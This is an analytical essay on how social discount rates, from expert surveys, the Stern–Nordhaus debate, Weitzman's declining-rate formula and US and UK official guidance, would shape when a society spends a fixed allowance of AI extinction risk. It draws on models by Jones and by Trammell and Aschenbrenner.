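Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018), in *Discounting disentangled*, identified 627 people who had published on social discounting in leading economics journals and received 197 usable replies in 2014. They asked each expert to imagine advising an international organisation on public projects whose effects last for generations, and to give a single value for the "rate of societal pure time preference" over more than 100 years. The 180 answers to this question had a median of 0.5% and a mean of 1.1%. The most common answer was zero, and the highest was 8%.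 Of the experts, 38% gave 0.1% or less.

Nesje, Drupp and colleagues, in *Philosophers and Economists Can Agree on the Intergenerational Discount Rate*, put the same questions to 46 philosophers who had written on the subject. Only 29 replied, and 15 of those gave numbers. Their median for ρ was zero. Among those who answered, 64% chose zero, compared with 25% of the economists. The philosophers' mean was still 0.9%, because a few gave high rates.

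In both groups, the most common reason for a positive rate was the risk that society might not survive, which is separate from impatience. One economist suggested about 0.2% to cover catastrophes. The averages therefore probably overstate support for pure time preference.

With ε = 1, the experts' rates give these plans for the allowance:

| Recommended ρ | Rate | Used in first 10 years | Half used after |
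|---|---|---|---|
| Median philosopher | 0% | no best plan | no best plan |
| Median economist | 0.5% | 5% | 139 years |
| Mean philosopher | 0.9% | 9% | 77 years |
| Mean economist | 1.1% | 10% | 63 years |
| Highest economist | 8% | 55% | 9 years |

At the rates most experts recommend, pure time preference produces only mild front-loading. The rate, ρ, would have to be about 7% for half of the allowance to be used within ten years.

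### Giving future generations no weight at all

A society that gives no weight to anyone not yet born would still count extinction as a large loss, because it would kill everyone alive. That loss is a reason not to take risks early, even though the early benefits go to living people and most of the loss from extinction falls on future people.

The economist Charles Jones has put numbers on it. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, models a person who can spend some income now to lower a one-off risk of extinction at the end of a decade. The best amount to spend, x, satisfies

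u′(c) = −P′(x) · β · V.

The left side is the value of an extra dollar of consumption today. On the right, −P′(x) is the fall in the probability of extinction that an extra dollar of safety spending buys. Jones multiplies it by V, the welfare the person can expect from the rest of their life, and by the discount factor β. In his baseline, V includes nobody else. The inputs are:

| Input | Baseline value |
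|---|---|
| Extinction risk with no safety spending | 1% |
| Share of that risk that spending could ever remove | 50% |
| Share of the removable risk that one year's GDP would remove | 50% |
| Value of a life | $10 million, or 180 years of average consumption |
| Time until the risk strikes | 10 years |
| Yearly discount factor | 0.99, or about 1% a year |
| η | 2 |

The $10 million is the value US government agencies use for the life of an average American, whom Jones takes to be 40 years old with 40 years left. Ten years later only 30 are left, so he reduces the value to $7.5 million. This reduction accounts for ageing, and the factor of 0.99 accounts separately for impatience. After ten years of discounting, the life is worth about 120 years of consumption. A 1% chance of losing it therefore costs about 1.2 years of consumption, or $68,000 per American.

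From these inputs, Jones calculates that the best plan is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If the initial risk is only 0.5%, the best spending level is 8.3% of GDP. If people also care about one future generation as large as the present one, the best level is 29.5%.

The 15.8% looks too high for the paper's own inputs. Over ten years it adds up to 1.58 years of income, but Jones values removing all the removable risk at only 0.6 years. This seems to be because the formula compares the benefit of ten years' spending with the cost of one. With the cost of all ten years included, the same inputs make the best spending zero, because the first dollar buys only about 42 cents' worth of safety. Spending becomes worthwhile when the initial risk is above about 2.4%. Jones cites a survey in which AI researchers gave median estimates of 5% or 10%,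 depending on the question. At 5%, the corrected formula gives 8.3% of GDP a year.

Even a society that cares only about people alive today should refuse a 1% extinction risk unless taking it brings each person benefits worth more than about 1.2 years of income. Raising the yearly discount rate from 1% to 3% lowers that threshold only to 1.0 years. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%, though he doesn't claim the response was optimal.

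Jones writes that Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley make a similar argument in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* They find that standard cost-benefit analysis can justify large spending against existential risks even if it gives no weight to future generations. Beard and Kaczmarek defend pure time preference on moral grounds, but they also doubt that it weakens the case for reducing those risks.

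Even if we ignore future generations, taking AI risk now is therefore justified only if the benefits to living people are large enough, and they might be. In earlier work, Jones found that fairly large risks can be worth taking if AI also lowers mortality.

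## Growth discounting when later people are richer

The growth term could shift much more weight toward the near term than pure time preference does. With η at 2 and growth of 2% a year, ηg is 4%, eight times the median economist's figure for ρ. But only some of the benefits a society might gain by accepting the risk lose value that fast as people get richer.

### Goods, percentage gains and years of life

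Suppose that each person's consumption, c, grows at rate g, and that an extra unit of consumption adds c^(−η) to that person's welfare. To use the depletion formula, the society needs to know how fast the welfare from a given benefit falls as the benefit is delayed.

If the benefit is a fixed amount of goods, such as $100 worth per person, the discount rate is the full consumption rate from the Ramsey rule, ρ + ηg.

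AI may instead make the whole economy more productive, letting everyone consume 1% more than they otherwise would. The richer people are, the more goods that 1% represents. The welfare gain is 0.01c · c^(−η), or 0.01 · c^(1−η), which falls at a rate of (η − 1)g a year, so the discount rate is ρ + (η − 1)g. If η is 1, the extra goods exactly offset the lower value of each unit, and growth doesn't affect the rate. If η is below 1, growth pushes the rate below ρ. *Why wait?* derives the same exponent for rewards that grow at an uncertain rate, and shows that volatility has the same effect as lowering g. At η = 2, a yearly volatility of 3% is equivalent to lowering g by less than 0.1 percentage points.

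If a medical advance adds a year to someone's life, the gain is the person's whole welfare for that year, u(c), which doesn't fall as people get richer. If η is above 1, u(c) rises towards a ceiling. With η = 2, for instance, u(c) = 1 − 1/c, where c = 1 is the level of consumption at which life is barely worth living. Once people are close to the ceiling, an added year is worth about as much in 2176 as in 2126, so ρ is the only remaining reason to discount it.

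With ρ = 1.5%, η = 2, g = 2% and ε = 1, the three kinds of benefit give these plans:

| What the risk buys | Discount rate | Value | Used in first 10 years | Half used after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed amount of goods | ρ + ηg | 5.5% | 42% | 13 years |
| A fixed percentage gain in consumption | ρ + (η − 1)g | 3.5% | 30% | 20 years |
| Added years of life | about ρ | 1.5% | 14% | 46 years |

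A ρ of 1.5% is on the high side. With the median economist's 0.5%, the ten-year shares are 36%, 22% and 5%.

The last row is slightly too high for people today, who are still some way below the ceiling. While u(c) is rising, its growth offsets part of ρ. The offset equals g divided by the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) sets that value at four. The offset is then 0.5 percentage points, so the discount rate on added years of life starts at 1.0% and rises towards 1.5%. The society uses 12% of its allowance in the first decade instead of 14%.

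AI would probably bring both more goods and longer lives. If half of the welfare from a risk taken today came from a fixed amount of goods and half from longer lives, the society would use 20% of the allowance in ten years. Discounting all of the welfare at 3.5%, the average of the two rates, would give 30%. The correct figure is lower because the goods lose most of their discounted value within a few decades, and after that longer lives account for nearly all the value of waiting.

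The growth term should use the growth in the recipients' own consumption. For people whose incomes have stagnated, g is zero, so even a fixed amount of goods is discounted only at ρ.

The British government already discounts health effects at a lower rate than other costs and benefits. HM Treasury's guidance on discounting (2026) uses 3.5% for ordinary costs and benefits, of which 2 points are the growth term, and 1.5% for effects on health and life, which leaves the growth term out. Of that 1.5%, 0.5 points are for impatience, and the rest allows for catastrophes and other unpredictable risks. A health benefit 30 years from now therefore counts for 64% of its undiscounted value, and any other benefit counts for 36%.

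*Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), which the Treasury commissioned, recommends abolishing the separate health rate. The Treasury would instead convert health into money, let its money value rise by about 2% a year, and discount it like everything else. At current rates this makes almost no difference, since a health benefit would keep 64.5% of its value over 30 years instead of 64.0%. The 2% fits the Treasury's η of 1. If η is 2, the money value of a year of life has to rise by at least 4% a year for the two methods to agree. To help settle the growth rate, Freeman and Groom want the Treasury to measure how fast people's willingness to pay for health rises with income.

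### Why growth doesn't shrink the loss from extinction

The growth term comes from multiplying a small change in consumption by the value of one extra unit. This method is accurate for small changes, such as a slightly cheaper train ticket or a slightly larger pension. Extinction takes away all of people's consumption and welfare, so the value of an extra unit is the wrong measure of that loss.

Extinction destroys the continuation value, V, which is the expected discounted welfare of the whole future given survival so far. For a population of constant size with no other risks, V is the sum of e^(−ρt) · u(c) over all future years. The discount rate in this sum is ρ, and growth affects V only by raising u(c).

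With the same numbers as before (ρ = 1.5%, η = 2, g = 2%, and a year of life worth four years of consumption), V is worth 76 years of welfare at today's level, compared with 67 years if there were no growth. An analyst who mistakenly discounted welfare at the consumption discount rate of 5.5% would get 18 years, and so would count extinction as only about a quarter as bad as it is.

Growth also increases the extra consumption needed to justify a given risk. In this example, accepting a 0.01% hazard in one year is worthwhile today if it raises that year's consumption by at least 3%. In 50 years, it would have to raise consumption by about 9%, because extra consumption will matter less to people by then and their lives will be worth slightly more.

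Freeman and Groom reach a similar view about public projects generally. They advise the Treasury to work out the welfare effects of the largest and most transformational projects directly, rather than rely on a schedule of discount rates.

### Growth that the accepted risk causes

Some people expect AI to raise economic growth to 10% a year or more. At 10%, consumption would double every seven years and be 20 times higher after thirty. With η = 2, the growth term would be 20% and the discount rate for goods 21.5%, so a society that applied this rate would use 88% of its allowance in the first decade. For percentage gains in consumption, the rate would be 11.5% and the share 68%. For years of life, the share would stay at about 14%.

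Such a rate is legitimate if the growth will happen whatever the society decides, for example because AI systems already in use will transform the economy without adding to the risk. But growth forecasts are uncertain, and the lower ones carry more weight in the long run. If growth is equally likely to be 2% or 10%, the expected weight on future goods corresponds to a rate of 10.6% for goods arriving in ten years and 7.8% for goods arriving in thirty. A society that fixed its plan on that basis would use 52% of its allowance in the first decade. The Treasury lowers its rate for distant years for a similar reason, from 3.5% to 3.0% after 30 years and 2.5% after 75. Its advisers Freeman and Groom recommend cutting the forecast of g from 2% to 1.5%, with an early review if growth forecasts change.

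Using a single growth forecast to set the discount rate is circular when growth depends on whether society accepts the risk. Suppose growth will be 10% if society accepts the risk of building more powerful AI, and 2% if it holds back. A planner who uses 10% growth to set the discount rate has already assumed that society takes the risk, and then uses that assumption to argue for taking it early. Using 2% assumes that society holds back. The planner can't use either rate to choose between the two futures, because each rate applies to only one of them.

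The solution is to add up welfare along each whole path, discounting at ρ, and compare the totals. Suppose a one-off gamble, if it succeeds, raises growth to 10% a year for thirty years, after which growth is 2%. If it fails, everyone dies at once. Without the gamble, growth is 2% throughout. As before, ρ is 1.5% and a year of life is worth four years of today's consumption.

| | η = 1 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|
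| Discount rate for goods during the boom | 11.5% | 21.5% |
| Largest extinction risk worth taking for the boom | 27% | 5.9% |
| Loss if the boom starts ten years later, as a share of V | 3.7% | 1.8% |

A higher η cuts the acceptable risk by more than three-quarters and halves the loss from waiting, because extra consumption then adds less to people's welfare. This happens even though a higher η nearly doubles the discount rate for goods, which seems to make the boom more urgent.

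With η = 2, even unlimited consumption starting tomorrow would justify a risk of at most 8.6%, because people today already have 80% of the highest possible welfare per year. Jones reached a similar result in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), which *AI acceleration* (Faster, please!) summarises as saying that even infinite wealth might not justify risking extinction. The figures in the table cover only higher consumption, so a boom that also cured diseases would be worth more.

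They also depend on the starting point. If most people were poor, society would be further below the ceiling, so it would gain more from the boom and lose more by waiting.

### Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model

So far the society has fixed its risk allowance in advance and chosen only when to use it. The economist Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, study a planner who instead decides each year how much consumption to give up for safety. Those decisions determine the total risk.

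Technology, A, determines the most that people could consume, and it grows at rate g. The planner lets them consume a share x of this maximum and gives up the rest, for example by banning dangerous production methods or paying for pandemic detection. The hazard rate is

h = δ̄ · A^α · x^β,

where δ̄ is a constant that sets the scale. Trammell and Aschenbrenner require three things of the exponents. Since α is above zero, better technology raises the hazard unless the planner responds. Since β is above α, the planner can always lower the hazard by holding consumption still and spending all further growth on safety. And β is above 1, so each further sacrifice lowers the hazard by less.

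Giving up 1% of consumption C lowers welfare by C^(1−η)/100 and lowers the hazard by β%, which is worth β · h · V/100. The planner therefore gives up no consumption while C^(1−η) exceeds β · h · V, and after that gives up just enough to keep the two equal.

While people are poor, extra consumption is valuable and the future is worth less, so the planner accepts every new technology and the hazard rises at αg a year. As people get richer, V rises and extra consumption loses value, until the planner starts giving up some consumption for safety. If η is above 1, the hazard then falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an existential risk Kuznets curve, after economists' proposal that pollution first grows with income and then declines.

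They illustrate it with ρ = 2%, η = 1.5, g = 2%, α = 1 and β = 2. Year 0 is 1949, when nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. They choose δ̄ so that the hazard is about 0.1% a year today and peaks about 25 years from now. The chance of surviving forever from today is then about 65%. In the long run, the hazard falls by 0.4% a year and technology still grows by 2% a year, but consumption grows by only 0.8% because the planner puts a growing share of output into safety.

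#### What long-run survival requires

In this model, long-run survival requires the yearly hazards to add up to a finite total, which happens only when η is above 1. C^(1−η) then shrinks as consumption grows, while V approaches a ceiling of 1/(ρ(η − 1)), so the hazard must shrink exponentially to satisfy the planner's condition. If η is exactly 1, the hazard falls in proportion to 1/t, which is too slow for a finite total. If η is below 1, the value of the future grows as fast as the value of extra consumption, so the hazard settles at a constant level above zero and catastrophe is eventually certain, even though the planner follows the model's recommendations.

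Growth must also continue, because if technology stops improving, the hazard stays constant and eventually causes a catastrophe. Growth slower than exponential can be enough, but with the numbers above, technology would have to grow faster than the fifth power of time.

These conditions don't depend on ρ. However patient or impatient a planner is, they have a chance of surviving forever if and only if η is above 1.

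#### What the discount rate changes

The discount rate affects how much risk the planner accepts in the meantime. Halving ρ doubles the ceiling on V. With the illustrative numbers, doubling V lowers the hazard in the later, richer period by about 43% and makes the planner start paying for safety about 23 years earlier, or roughly now.

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, the hazard eventually falls at (η − 1) times the growth rate of consumption, or 0.5 × 0.8% = 0.4% a year. Pure time preference (ρ) does not affect this rate, because the planner compares each year's consumption with the value of the future in that same year, which leaves no delay to discount. A higher ρ mainly makes the planner accept more risk. Under a fixed allowance, a higher ρ instead makes the hazard fall faster, so the planner takes more of the risk early.

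Growth lowers the hazard, as patience does, because a richer planner spends more on safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner compare multiplying technology A by some factor with dividing the rate of time preference ρ by the same factor. In a rich society, the two changes lower the hazard equally if η is 2 + α/(β − α), which is 3 with their values of α and β. At their η of 1.5, halving ρ lowers the hazard by 43%, while doubling A lowers it by only 13%.

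#### Does faster growth reduce the total risk?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner mainly conclude that faster growth usually lowers total risk. In their example, a sudden ten-year jump in technology raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points, because humanity skips ten years with a risk of about 0.1% a year. If they are right about AI, a society that holds back may use up part of its allowance just by staying longer in a dangerous period.

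This depends on where the danger comes from. Moving faster reduces state hazard, which builds up with time. But as Gan notes, it doesn't change step hazard, the danger of each new advance. Trammell and Aschenbrenner account for step hazard by adding a factor for the speed of progress, raised to a power ζ. Without any safety policy, faster progress lowers total risk if ζ is below 1, leaves it unchanged at 1 and raises it above 1. Once the planner is spending on safety, a brief acceleration lowers total risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(η − 1), which is 5 with the numbers above. The range is wider partly because they assume that a single safety measure can cover many experiments at once. That is reasonable for monitoring sewage for new viruses, but not for protective equipment that every laboratory needs.

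A newer version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), concludes that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and may well be high. Below that rate, a society can increase consumption and reduce risk by growing faster. According to passages quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), the safest growth rate is finite if running experiments faster makes each one more dangerous, but it is still above zero as long as there is any state hazard.

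Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn against reading their result as a case against regulation, since much of the safety in their model comes from strict regulation arriving sooner. The result also applies only when all technologies speed up together, not when AI advances without a matching advance in the tools that make it safe. In one of their examples, safety improves on a fixed timetable, and faster technology makes catastrophe certain where survival had been possible.

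Their planner also makes the best decision every year. They concede that a bad enough policy could reverse the result, and note that Shulman and Thornley think governments spend far too little on existential risk. From Shulman and Thornley's estimate that $400 billion spent over a decade would cut existential risk by at least a twentieth, they calculate a β of about 87, whereas their illustration uses 2. With a β of 87 and the other numbers unchanged, the planner should have started making sacrifices before today, which supports Shulman and Thornley's view. *The Economics of p(doom)* lists a lack of coordination among the forces that could keep the hazard from falling, and competition between AI companies would be an obvious example.

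The philosopher David Thorstad raised a more basic objection to Aschenbrenner's 2020 draft. According to a summary of Thorstad's *High risk, low reward*, the draft made consumption the source of the risk, while the most worrying risks probably come from technology. In the 2024 version the hazard depends directly on technology, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe this meets the objection. It does so only if β is greater than α, meaning that money and restraint can always reduce risk faster than new technology adds to it, which nobody has yet shown for AI.

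## Stern, Nordhaus and the choice of numbers

Every plan for the allowance needs values for ρ, η and g. Economists argued most publicly over how to choose them after 2006, when Nicholas Stern published a review of the economics of climate change for the British government. Stern wanted the world to spend about 1% of GDP a year on cutting emissions, starting at once. William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who had studied the subject for three decades, recommended modest cuts at first and deeper ones later. Their recommendations differed mostly because they used different discount rates.

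| | ρ | η | g | r = ρ + ηg | Value today of $100 in a century |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern (2006) | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | $25 |
| Nordhaus (2007) | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% | $0.41 |

A loss a century away counts sixty times as much at Stern's rate as at Nordhaus's. In *A Review of the Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, Nordhaus (2007) argued that Stern's call for immediate action depended on the near-zero ρ together with the choice of η, and would not hold under more conventional assumptions.

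Nordhaus had tested this by putting Stern's ρ into his own model, DICE. Dasgupta (2006), in *Accounting for well-being*, reports the results, which Nordhaus supplied. DICE at the time used a ρ that started at 3% and fell to about 1% over 300 years, and it estimated the damage from one more ton of carbon at $13. Lowering ρ to 0.1% raised the estimate to about $150. Since η was 1 in both runs, the change in ρ alone caused this elevenfold increase. When Nordhaus also made the worst case somewhat more alarming, the estimate rose to $400, above Stern's figure of $310.

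Weitzman (2007), in *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, reduces the dispute to one sum. Suppose the world gives up 1% of GDP now to avoid losing 5% of GDP in a century. The benefit per unit of cost is

5 · e^(−100(r − g)).

Here r − g equals ρ + (η − 1)g, the discount rate for percentage gains in consumption. The project returns 4.5 times its cost with Stern's numbers and 0.15 times with Nordhaus's.

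Replacing only Stern's ρ with Nordhaus's 1.5% gives a return of 1.1, and replacing only η gives 1.2. Either change alone leaves the project barely worth doing, but both together make it a clear loss.

The same argument had already taken place in the early 1990s. The economist William Cline used a ρ of zero, an η of 1.5 and growth of 1%, which gives a discount rate of 1.5%. He also recommended strong early action, and Nordhaus objected.

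### Choosing the rate on ethical grounds

Stern's method, which economists call prescriptive, sets ρ and η by ethical judgment. If later people's welfare deserves the same weight as ours, ρ is close to zero, as Stern's is. The choice of η depends on how much to favour poorer people. Growth is the only input that needs a forecast.

Partha Dasgupta, a Cambridge economist, accepted Stern's 0.1% but called his η of 1 "deeply unsatisfactory". Stern treated people equally whenever they lived, but gave little weight to whether money went to the rich or the poor. When η is 1, a 1% rise in consumption is worth as much to a millionaire as to a labourer. That implies the present generation should make large sacrifices for later generations even if those generations will be much better off.

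To show how much saving Stern's values imply, Dasgupta applied them to a simple economy where investment returns 4% a year. Ramsey's formula then gives a saving rate of 97.5% of GDP, while Britain was saving about 15%. Weitzman makes the same objection and gets a saving rate of about 100% whatever the return.

The 97.5% figure is less damaging than it looks, because the formula assumes that saving is the only source of growth. In a richer model, better technology also keeps raising output, however little people save. If technology drives long-run growth, capital earns 30% of income, and 5% of the capital stock wears out each year, the best saving rate on a steady path is 0.3 × (g + 5%)/(r + 5%). That is about 30% of GDP with Stern's numbers and 20% with Nordhaus's. A rate of 30% is high for Britain, but it would not impoverish anyone.

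Dasgupta also faulted Stern for not testing how far the advice depended on η, since a higher η can push either way. It gives less weight to benefits for people who will be richer, but more weight to protecting people who may turn out poor. Weitzman has a formula that shows both effects. If growth varies randomly from year to year with a standard deviation of σ, the rate for a safe benefit is

ρ + ηg − ½η²σ².

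With growth averaging 2% and a σ of 2%, the last term is tiny, so raising η raises the rate. With a σ of 10%, raising η from 2 to 4 lowers the rate from ρ + 2% to ρ. For the allowance, if η is 2 and ρ is 1.5%, a σ of 10% would lower the rate on fixed goods from 5.5% to 3.5%, and the share used in the first decade from 42% to 30%. Ordinary economies are much less volatile than that, but an economy that AI was transforming might not be.

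Weitzman's deeper complaint is that Stern set ρ from philosophy and ignored how people actually save and invest. He compares this to an economist who prefers apples to oranges and assumes that everyone else does too. Like the earlier appeal to people's own impatience, the complaint has less force for choices that affect people not yet born. Weitzman grants that Stern may be partly right about this, but is not convinced that such strong advice should rest on such unusual values.

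### Matching observed returns

Nordhaus chooses ρ and η so that his model reproduces the returns and saving seen in real economies, a method economists call descriptive. The main argument for it is opportunity cost. A dollar invested at 5.5% a year grows to about $245 in a century, so a climate project that turns a dollar into $50 of avoided damage leaves later people worse off than an ordinary investment would. In Dasgupta's description of this position, it is both fairer and more efficient to invest in machinery and skills now and pay for cutting emissions later, out of a larger income.

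The argument carries over to some uses of the allowance. If early AI brings $100 of extra goods, people can invest them and leave their grandchildren much more than $100. But if the present generation spends the proceeds on itself, the later generation gets less of the allowance and nothing in return. The argument also fails for years of life, because nobody can invest an extra year of a patient's life in 2030 to give someone else five extra years in 2060.

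The method also requires a single market return, but different assets earn different returns. Weitzman puts the average return after inflation at about 1% a year on short-term US government debt and about 7% on shares. When ρ, average growth and its standard deviation are all 2% and η is 2, standard theory predicts almost the same return on both, 5.9% on government debt and 6.0% on shares. Economists have written thousands of articles trying to explain the actual six-point gap, without reaching agreement.

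Weitzman chooses between the two returns by asking how closely the project's payoff follows the economy. The higher rate applies if the project pays most when everyone is already rich, and the lower rate applies if its payoff is unrelated to the economy. Most climate models treat damages as a percentage of output, so the payoff follows the economy exactly and the rate should be about 7%. But Weitzman points out that warming mainly affects outdoor activities such as farming and coastal recreation, which may have little to do with progress in computing or medicines. If half of the payoff follows the economy, the average weight on a benefit in a century is (e^(−7) + e^(−1))/2, which corresponds to a rate of only 1.7%.

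The benefits of AI could fall anywhere in this range. Higher productivity pays more in a larger economy almost by definition, while a cure for a childhood cancer is worth having in a boom or a slump. Here is what the allowance model gives with ε, the measure of how fast returns to risk diminish, set at 1:

| How much of the benefit follows the economy | Rate on a benefit in 100 years | Allowance used in first 10 years |
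|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 10% |
| Half | 1.7% | 15% |
| All | 7.0% | 50% |

Even when analysts agree on the return, it doesn't tell them ρ. The Ramsey rule is one equation with two unknown preferences, so many pairs of values fit the same data. Weitzman suggests a "trio of twos" (ρ = 2%, η = 2, g = 2%) as roughly what most economists would find reasonable. That gives an r of 6%, but Weitzman lists two other pairs that give the same rate. For the allowance, they differ in only one column:

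| ρ | η | Used in first 10 years, fixed goods | Same, percentage gains | Same, added years of life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2 | 45% | 33% | 18% |
| 1% | 2.5 | 45% | 33% | 10% |
| 0% | 3 | 45% | 33% | no best plan |

The figures for goods depend on r, and those for percentage gains depend on r − g, so market data and a growth forecast determine both. The figures for added years of life depend on ρ alone once people's welfare is close to its ceiling. Interest rates can't determine how fast to take risks for the sake of longer lives, at least not without an independent estimate of η.

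Stern (2013), in *Ethics, Equity and the Economics of Climate Change*, replied that much of the debate over discounting contained serious analytical errors. Some came from overlooking problems with market information, and others from paying too little attention to how large the damages could be. Market rates might also already reflect investors' fears about AI. A climate disaster, like extinction, could be too large a change for a discount rate to measure.

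Weitzman, who rejected Stern's numbers, ended up close to this view. He argues that spending on climate change is mainly insurance against a small chance of ruin, and that a few very bad outcomes may account for most of the result of the calculation. Stern's advice may therefore have been better than the model behind it.

### What the two sets of numbers do to the allowance

Applying each economist's numbers to the 1% allowance, with ε still at 1, gives these shares for the first decade. Each middle row changes one of Stern's values to Nordhaus's.

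| Values | Rate for fixed goods | Used in first 10 years | Rate for percentage gains | Used in first 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 1.4% | 13% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Stern, with g = 2% | 2.1% | 19% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Stern, with η = 2 | 2.7% | 24% | 1.4% | 13% |
| Stern, with ρ = 1.5% | 2.8% | 24% | 1.5% | 14% |
| Nordhaus | 5.5% | 42% | 3.5% | 30% |

If AI provides a fixed quantity of goods, Nordhaus's discount rate is about three times Stern's. If it instead raises everyone's consumption by a percentage, Nordhaus's rate is thirty times Stern's, because Stern's η of 1 removes growth from his rate.

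Changing ρ alone has almost the same effect as changing η alone. But η multiplies growth, so it matters more when growth is higher. The two rates for fixed goods differ by 4.1 percentage points, of which 1.4 come from the disagreement over ρ and 2.7 from the growth term, in which both η and g differ. For percentage gains, the gap is 3.4 points, with 1.4 from ρ and 2.0 from the growth term. In both cases, η contributes more than ρ, but only when combined with the higher growth forecast.

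For added years of life, by contrast, η has only a slight effect, and the society discounts at close to ρ. If a year of life is worth four years of consumption, as assumed earlier, the society uses 12% of its allowance in the first decade with Nordhaus's numbers and only about 0.2% with Stern's. Stern's η of 1 puts no ceiling on welfare, so an added year of life becomes more valuable as people get richer, at first faster than the 0.1% discount reduces its value. With his numbers, the society therefore accepts slightly more hazard each year for about 700 years before starting to reduce it.

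Someone who shared Stern's ethical views about time could still reach Nordhaus's plan for goods. If they kept ρ at 0.1% and g at 2% but raised η to 2.7, their discount rate for goods would be 5.5%, and they would use 42% of the allowance in the first decade. If the allowance bought only longer lives, they would use about 1% of it in that decade. The timing of AI risk therefore depends less on whether someone sides with Stern or Nordhaus than on whether they expect AI mostly to make people richer or mostly to keep them alive.

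### What governments use

The United States has changed its official discount rate twice since 2023. The rate appears in Circular A-4, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) guidance on how agencies should weigh the costs and benefits of regulations. Under the 2003 version, agencies had to calculate results at both 3%, to represent how people trade off consuming now against consuming later, and 7%, to represent the return on private investment. Using both rates was a compromise between the safe and the risky return.

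OMB revised the circular in November 2023, lowering the main rate to 2% and dropping the 7% rate, according to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell. The American Economic Association says the rate was 2.0% for effects up to 2079 and then declined gradually to 1.1% for effects from 2164 to 2172. OMB planned to update the figures every three years.

The revision did not last that long. EDGI's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* notes that President Trump's Executive Order 14192 revoked it and brought back the 2003 version. *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4* dates OMB's withdrawal to February 2025, less than a year after the new rules began to apply to proposed regulations and about a month after they began to apply to most others. In April 2025, the head of OMB also revoked the 2023 edition of Circular A-94, a sister document covering federal programmes,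 and reinstated the 1992 edition (Vought 2025, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*).

OMB still publishes lower rates for narrower purposes, such as agencies' decisions about whether to lease or buy a building. OMB (2026) lists rates from 3.4% for three years to 4.1% for thirty. These are forecasts of the interest on government bonds and are not suited to weighing regulations. They include inflation, so they are not directly comparable with the 3% and 7%, which exclude it.

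Britain builds its rate from ρ and η, as Stern did. Spackman (2011), in *Government discounting controversies*, found that this approach had become fairly well established in official practice, at least in Europe. The Treasury's 2026 guidance keeps the falling schedule described in the last section, starting at 3.5%. In *A formula for success* (2020), the consultancy Oxera traces the idea of a falling schedule to a report it wrote in 2002.

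These official rates would give the following plans for an allowance that buys fixed amounts of goods. For the falling schedules, the last rate mentioned above is assumed to continue forever.

| Official rate | Used in first 10 years | Half used after |
|---|---|---|
| US, 2003 version, consumption rate (3%) | 26% | 23 years |
| US, 2003 version, investment rate (7%) | 50% | 10 years |
| US, 2023 version (2% falling to 1.1%), withdrawn | 16% | 41 years |
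| UK (3.5% falling to 2.5%) | 27% | 22 years |

Either method can produce the lower rate. In 2023, American officials working from market returns chose 2%, while British officials working from ρ and η have kept a rate well above that. Drupp and colleagues also asked their experts for the whole consumption discount rate. The median answer was 2%, the same as the American figure, and more than three-quarters found that rate acceptable. At 2%, the first decade gets 18% of the allowance, which is closer to Stern's plan than to Nordhaus's, although the median expert gives ρ a higher value than Stern does.

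No government has considered these rates with a risk allowance in mind, and the rates all apply to goods and money. A ministry that used the 7% rate unchanged to decide when to accept AI risk would be using the return on private investment to value people's lives.

### Why averaging rival rates gives a falling rate

Weitzman explains that a planner who is unsure whether to use Stern's or Nordhaus's discount rate should average the discount factors, e^(−rt), because these are what multiply future benefits. Discounting at 3.45%, the average of the two rates, would be a mistake.

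In Weitzman's example, the right rate is equally likely to be 6% or 1.4%. Over a century, the discount factors are 0.0025 and 0.247, and their average is 0.125. The single rate that gives this average factor is about 2%, far below the 3.7% average of the two rates. If the right rate is equally likely to be 1% or 5%, the equivalent single rate over a century is about 1.7%.

Here is the same calculation for the rates of Stern and Nordhaus, with equal odds on each:

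| Years ahead | Factor at 1.4% | Factor at 5.5% | Average factor | Single rate that gives the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 3.4% |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 3.2% |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.28 | 2.5% |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.004 | 0.13 | 2.1% |
| 200 | 0.06 | 0.00002 | 0.03 | 1.7% |

The single rate falls because the high rate gradually drops out of the average. After a century, Nordhaus's factor is so small that changing it would hardly affect the result, and nearly everything depends on the chance that Stern is right. Weitzman's general formula for a set of possible rates rᵢ with probabilities pᵢ is

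r(t) = −(1/t) · ln(Σ pᵢ e^(−rᵢt)).

If a planner is unsure which discount rate is right, the effective rate starts at the average of the candidate rates and falls towards the lowest one as the benefits get further away. Even a planner who gave Stern's rate only a 10% chance of being right would discount benefits 500 years away at about 1.9% a year.

Under the averaged discount factors, 2.2% of the risk allowance falls in the first year and 19% in the first decade, and half is used in 37 years. Under a constant discount rate of 3.45%, the midpoint, 3.4% falls in the first year and 29% in the first decade, and half is used in 20 years. Someone undecided between Stern and Nordhaus should therefore plan to hold back more risk for later than the midpoint rate implies.

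### Why such plans get revised

As with discounting for kinship, a falling rate leads later generations to disagree with today's plan. An undecided planner in 2026 discounts the step from 2126 to 2127 at about 1.5%, because Stern's rate dominates at that distance. An equally undecided planner in 2126 discounts the same step at about 3.4%, and will want to use the remaining allowance faster than planned in 2026.

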